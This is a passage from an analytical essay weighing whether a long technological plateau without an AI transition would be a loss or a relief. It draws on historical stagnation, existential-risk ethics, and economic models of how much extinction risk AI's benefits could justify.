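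Some readers told Karnofsky that a limit a few thousand years away was too distant to matter to them. He replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to take the view of an observer billions of years old, to whom the present growth rate has only just begun. The readers' objection is fair for someone asking about the next three centuries, because the atomic limit rules out steady growth forever but would allow a steady 2% for far longer than any government or company has existed.

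### Stalls in the past

Technological progress has slowed for centuries before, though never everywhere at once. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese inventors developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass for navigation. Around 1090 the official Su Song built a water-driven astronomical clock tower, but later generations lost the knowledge of how to make one. China remained rich and its population grew enormously, but by the nineteenth century European technology was far ahead. Historians disagree about when the slowdown began and how complete it was.

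Scientific progress also slowed in the Islamic world. According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, scholars dispute the timing, but the slowdown clearly happened at some point between 1200 and 1400. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the largest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 copies of books, while European presses printed around a billion.

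Tokugawa Japan restricted foreign contact from the 1630s until American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Farming, trade and literacy improved in the meantime, but the country missed the Industrial Revolution. After the ports opened, it industrialised within a few decades.

According to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, no society stays at the forefront of technology for long, a general pattern he calls Cardwell's law after the historian Donald Cardwell. Mokyr thinks this happens because people who profit from existing methods eventually gain enough power to block new ones. Technology as a whole kept advancing because rival societies took the lead when the old leaders faltered.

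These cases show that a stall can last for centuries. They are weak evidence about a worldwide stall, because outsiders ended these stalls or overtook the stalled societies, and a single world order would have no outside competitor. Bostrom, in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, points out that when one country stopped growing, others continued and could eventually invade it or force it to reform.

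Suppose ten societies have stopped innovating and each has a 0.1% chance of starting again in any year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one restarts is about 1% a year, and the worldwide stall has a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. If all ten share a culture and government, so that they behave as one society, the chance of a 300-year stall is 74%. Global connections spread inventions quickly, which makes a stall less likely to begin, but they could also spread the attitudes or rules that keep one going.

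Schliesser thinks political division helps new ideas emerge. China's most fertile period in philosophy, the age of the Hundred Schools of Thought, was also the Warring States period, and Renaissance Italy was also politically divided. MacAskill says Chinese culture had become rigid by the time of the Song dynasty. If so, rigid values did not prevent rapid invention, since the Song was one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history. Rivalry in AI is strong today, especially between the United States and China, so the world does not yet behave as one society.

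### How long MacAskill expects stagnation to last

MacAskill estimated a 35% chance that growth would stagnate this century, while five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated 5%. The estimates differ partly because MacAskill thought advanced AI was much less likely to arrive in time to prevent stagnation than they did. He has since shifted to working mainly on AGI, according to an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

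*What We Owe The Future* argues that stagnation is unlikely to be permanent because, without AGI to preserve one set of values indefinitely, cultures would keep changing over thousands of years until one of them restarted growth. This might take a long time if the world shared a single culture hostile to science, or if there were too few people to make much progress. A country that tried to rebuild its population would wait hundreds of years for the economic benefit, so it would need some other reason to try.

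In MacAskill's illustration, stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting 200 years and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000, which gives an expected length of 1,180 years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000). The unlikely case contributes 1,000 of those years. Someone who accepted these figures should still think recovery within two centuries is 90% likely.

### What could make a plateau last

A plateau can last for a long time only if the yearly chance of escaping it starts low or keeps falling. A decline in the number of researchers would make it fall. If the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number falls by 1% a year, the chance follows the last row of the table. This is the probabilistic version of the ceiling on knowledge in a world with a shrinking population. MacAskill compares such a world to one in which only Switzerland innovates. Schliesser replies that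 the comparison leaves out how much the world would gain if everyone were as well educated as the Swiss.

Lost skills could lower the chance further. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually made fewer bone tools, then stopped about 3,500 years ago. Their knowledge existed only in memories and habits, whereas modern knowledge is spread across a huge number of libraries and computers. But a library can't replace the experience of people who run a chip factory. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a shrinking industry could lose that skill even if every manual survived.

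Cheap resources look less likely to run out soon. The surface coal that remained in 2010 held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the world obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Over many centuries, though, a society that never found replacements would use up its fuel. A Happier World, a video series, argues that a world stuck with 1920s technology would eventually have done so and collapsed. Running out of fuel would therefore be more likely to end a plateau than to preserve it.

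Other disasters could also end a plateau. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* argues that a world that stops advancing may stay at a level of technology where it can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself. If each year carried a 0.1% chance of a transition and a 0.2% chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, a plateau would have a 41% chance of lasting 300 years. Without the risk of catastrophe, the chance would be 74%.

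AI might also become too expensive to improve. Suppose the next important advance would cost ten times what anyone could afford. An economy that grew by 2% a year and spent a constant share of its output on AI could pay for it after 116 years. At 0.5% growth this would take more than 460 years, and without growth it would never happen. But if each dollar kept buying 26% more computing power a year, as it did in the data on leading machines from 2019 to 2025, the wait would be only ten years. The barrier would last for centuries only if progress in both chips and algorithms stopped. Even then, a country desperate for more talented researchers might try human cloning, although most people would find this abhorrent. One of the scientists who cloned macaque monkeys said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning humans.

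A stable regime could block all these routes at once, which makes it the most plausible cause of a plateau lasting many centuries. It would need to control the whole world, or at least every country capable of advanced research, and to prevent later rulers from changing course. AI might help by watching laboratories and dissidents, even if it never became superintelligent. Bostrom suggests that new surveillance technology might make a world order immune to revolt.

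Schliesser objects that someone would first have to establish such an order. MacAskill relies on work that imagines most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create an institution that can defend itself for millions of years. Schliesser considers this close to assuming world peace. Conquest could also establish such an order, but the conqueror would probably need a decisive advantage in technology, and AI is among the most likely sources of one. A regime that conquered the world this way might preserve a plateau for centuries, but only after the kind of sudden change that a future without a decisive transition is supposed to exclude.

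## Would it be a loss or a relief?

One influential definition puts a permanent plateau in the same category as human extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, survives but never reaches it (permanent stagnation), reaches it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it well but is later ruined. The three forms of permanent stagnation are plateauing, a collapse with no recovery, and an endless cycle of collapses. Even a rich and peaceful world would count as an existential catastrophe if its technology stayed at the level of 2100 until the Sun made Earth uninhabitable.

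### Why a pleasant world could count as a catastrophe

Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation in descriptive terms, so the label doesn't by itself imply that such a world is bad. He accepts that one existential catastrophe could be welcome if it prevented a worse one. The case against a plateau depends on the further assumptions that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists.

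If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 people could live on it. Bostrom's lower bound for a civilisation that spreads through space is 10^34 years of biological human life, or about 10^32 lives. A permanent plateau on Earth would contain one life for every 10^16 in that civilisation. After extinction there would be none, so on this arithmetic a comfortable plateau is almost as bad as extinction. Most people would find that hard to believe, which is a reason to examine the assumptions behind it.

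Calling a plateau a loss assumes, among other things, that a mature civilisation would use its technology well. Bostrom describes a future in which machines replace people but have no conscious experience, so nobody is left to enjoy the civilisation's great wealth. A plateau that prevented this outcome would not be a loss.

Many people also reject the idea that value adds up across lives. Someone who thinks we have no duty to create extra happy people would see no loss in the missing 10^32 lives. Someone who cares about how good lives are on average would regret only the gap between life on the plateau and life in a mature civilisation. That gap might be large, but it would not grow with the number of people who never existed.

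Bostrom argues that other ethical outlooks also support preventing existential catastrophes. For example, the philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a shared project that includes a more just society, scientific knowledge, the arts and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, but a plateau would end much less of it, since people could still reform their laws, write music and raise children. Adams also values continuity with the past, which a plateau would probably preserve better than a sudden transition.

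A stronger argument against a permanent plateau starts from moral uncertainty. We may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so Bostrom recommends keeping options open and becoming wiser before making irreversible choices. Unlike a temporary plateau, a permanent one would close off most of those options.

### What delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement, assuming that the value of individual lives adds up. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

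Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of centuries wastes only a tiny fraction of what extinction would waste. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a 300-year plateau would be worth having if it reduced the risk by just 0.00003 percentage points.

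The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the permanent loss of the future instead of the value lost through delay. Confusing the two makes a temporary plateau look far worse than it is. For someone who counts all future lives equally, nearly all the danger of a temporary plateau is that some other disaster will kill everyone in the meantime or that the plateau will never end.

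### The case for relief

The most obvious benefit of a plateau is that no AI takes over. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65, and in *full speed ahead* he calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who shares his fear would be greatly relieved to learn that AI had stalled.

A plateau would also leave people in control, so they could notice and correct their mistakes, and it would give courts and legislatures time to adapt.

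Bostrom's 2013 paper also supports this case. It compares research to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons could have been such a technology if they had not required rare and expensive material. A society that keeps drawing before it has learned to coordinate will eventually draw such a ball. A plateau reduces this risk because society has largely stopped making new discoveries.

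### When waiting becomes the greater risk

A plateau still has dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered disease. Suppose they carry a small, constant chance of extinction each year. The table shows how long the accumulated risk takes to match the one-off risk of a decisive transition, assuming that a successful transition makes the world safe.

| One-off risk of the transition | Years to match it at 0.1% a year | Years to match it at 0.02% a year |
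|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 105 | 530 |
| 30% | 360 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 690 | 3,500 |

The yearly existential risk is very uncertain. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%, and 10% per century is about 0.1% a year. But he expected most of the danger to come from technologies that didn't yet exist, and a plateau would prevent many of those. The remaining risk could therefore be well below 0.1% a year, although existing weapons and AI systems would probably get cheaper and spread to more people. Natural disasters hardly matter here, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the chance of them causing human extinction is less than one in 870,000 each year. At that rate, the cumulative risk would take more than 90,000 years to reach 10%.

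The table compares a transition with never having one. If the transition is going to happen anyway, a plateau only postpones its risk and adds the danger of the waiting period. If the transition carries a 10% risk whenever it comes, going ahead now gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. Waiting 100 years with a 0.1% risk each year, and then going ahead, gives 81%. To make up for the wait, people would have to cut the transition risk from 10% to 0.5% during the century. If the yearly risk were 0.02%, cutting the transition risk to 8.2% would be enough.

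*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this comparison to give a rule for when to stop waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than background risk lowers the chance of surviving that year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk is 10%, waiting a year has to lower the transition risk by at least 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

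AI safety research could probably progress that fast for a while, but a plateau may be a poor time for it. Bostrom assumes in his later work on timing that safety research goes fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the real thing. During a plateau they would have only weaker systems to study, possibly for generations. Political preparation depends less on having the finished system.

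MacAskill worries about stagnation partly because it would leave people less able to respond to existential risks. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* says he sees it as "a terrifying prospect". His illustration shows why even an unlikely long plateau matters. It assumes a 90% chance that stagnation lasts 200 years and a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000. If the annual risk of extinction were 0.1%, the chance of extinction before recovery would be 18% in the short case and almost 100% in the long one, or 26% overall. If the annual risk were 0.02%, the overall chance would be 12%, mostly from the long case.

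### Can growth make the world safer?

These calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant, but the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that growth could lower it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) separates state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones.

If all the danger is state risk, permanent stagnation guarantees an eventual catastrophe, because the yearly risk never falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would again face the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century. If the world repeated that century often enough, it would presumably end in disaster at some point.

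Growth offers a way out because it makes people rich enough to pay for safety. In the model, the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, δ̄ is a constant, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep after making sacrifices for safety. The exponents α and β measure how strongly technology and consumption raise the risk. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if nothing else changes. But as people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they choose a lower *x*. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern the authors call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

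In the main simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1%. It rises for roughly 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the yearly risk instead stayed at today's level, the cumulative risk would reach the same total in about 400 years and keep rising.

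By the same simulation's formulas, however, stopping at today's technology would give humanity a better chance of survival over any period up to roughly 250 years. Growth makes the next few decades more dangerous, and its benefits take a long time to outweigh that. Someone who cares mostly about the next few generations could therefore accept the whole model and still welcome a plateau.

The results also change if the danger comes from developing new technologies, because complete stagnation is then the safest path. If each new technology carries a fixed risk regardless of how fast the others arrive, the speed of growth does not affect the total risk as long as people eventually develop them all. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be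 high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

This is a good argument against a permanent plateau, but a much weaker one against a world that changes slowly. An economy that grew by 2% a year without a decisive transition would still get richer and could spend more on safety.

The model also assumes that governments choose the best available policies, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse the result. Governments may also be able to speed up vaccines while slowing the engineering of pathogens, which would be safer than changing the pace of everything at once. According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the newer model technology raises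 the risk directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think answers him. However, wealth still makes the world safe only if it can buy protection against the dangers in question. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2020 that under some conditions nothing could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

If no transition comes, people miss out on the wealth it might have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction that wealth could justify.

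In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the risk is 1% a year, people lose the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and gain 10%, so they should continue. If the risk is 2%, they lose 12% and should stop at once.

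As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption, so at a risk of 1% they should keep using the AI only until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a curvature parameter. With a curvature of one, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of two, consumption can add only a limited amount to well-being, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

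Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. The middle column assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The last column assumes that AI halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
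|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of two or three, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra purchases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same dividing line in a model where extinction risk grows with consumption. Above a curvature of one, a planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

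Placing more weight on the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a curvature of two, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

Jones compares AI with a world that grows by 2% a year and has no risk of extinction, which is better than many plateaus would be. With a curvature of two, lowering that growth to 0.5% raises the acceptable risk in his formula from 4.9% to 9.3%. If the plateau also has a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that successful AI would remove, the acceptable risk rises to about 14%. A slow and dangerous plateau therefore justifies taking nearly three times as much risk, but still less than the 30% used in the break-even table.

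The model also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added it, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause was best in some cases.

### What people alive today would lose

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who already exist and focuses on what they would gain from longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

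He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

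Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, since waiting might make the launch safer. The next table shows how long people should wait at different rates of safety progress. The last two columns assume that they count each future year of life for 3% less than the year before.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | 1% a year, with discounting | 10% a year, with discounting |
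|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | No wait | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 29 years | 11 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 76 years | 16 years |

Most of these waits are much shorter than a human lifetime. If the risk is 50% or more and never falls, people who discount the future should never launch. Otherwise, a century-long plateau would be a serious loss for people alive today, because nearly all of them would die before it ended.

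People's interests conflict, however. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than young, well-off people, who can wait. Bostrom notes that this could turn a pause into a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation of leaders may postpone the launch again.

The case for speed depends heavily on the assumption that only superintelligence can defeat ageing. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for it might make sense. An AI plateau would be much less of a loss if ordinary research, helped by existing AI, made good progress against ageing.

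Häggström's objection to accelerating AI was aimed partly at this paper. One reason for unease is that counting years of life makes a 10% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones also treats the two as equivalent, but notes that many people instinctively disagree. If extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, the acceptable risks are lower than in either model. A calculation based on people's own lifespans also leaves out many people's wish for their grandchildren to live and their culture to continue.

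### How the verdict depends on ethics

A plateau that lasts 150 years outlasts everyone alive today, so for them it is almost as bad, or as good, as one that never ends. But the difference between the two is enormous for someone who counts all future lives equally.

| What matters most | A plateau of a century or two | A permanent plateau |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | A loss if superintelligence would greatly extend their lives at an acceptable risk, otherwise a relief | Much the same |
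| All future people, with confidence that a transformed world would be good | A relief if the time makes the transition safe enough | Among the worst outcomes |
| All future people, with serious doubt that it would be good | A relief if the time makes a good outcome more likely | Possibly a relief |

In the second row, the chance that a temporary plateau becomes permanent counts as heavily as a risk of extinction. Suppose a plateau is expected to last a century, has a 2% chance of never ending and carries a 0.02% risk of extinction each year. The chance of reaching the transition is then 96%. To justify the wait, people would have to reduce a 10% transition risk to about 6%. If the plateau were certain to end, reducing it to 8.2% would be enough.

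The same ethical view implies that even a 90% risk of extinction would be worth taking to escape a permanent plateau, because the plateau would contain almost none of the lives that a good mature civilisation could support. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that value adds up across future lives without limit.

The risk of a terrible future, by contrast, can make a permanent plateau preferable even if value does add up. If a good transformed world counts as +1, an equally bad one as −1, and extinction and a permanent plateau both as roughly zero, a transition is worth attempting only if a good world is more likely than a bad one. If the bad world is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the good one has to be more than ten times as likely as the bad one.

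MacAskill is fairly optimistic about those odds. He argues in *What We Owe The Future* that people mostly use their resources to benefit themselves or others, while harm is usually a side effect, so a richer civilisation should do more good than harm. But side effects can be very large: hardly anyone who buys cheap meat wants animals to suffer, yet farms keep billions of them in poor conditions. A mature civilisation could cause far more harm if the victims had no power to object, and it could keep doing so for much longer than any plateau on Earth could last.
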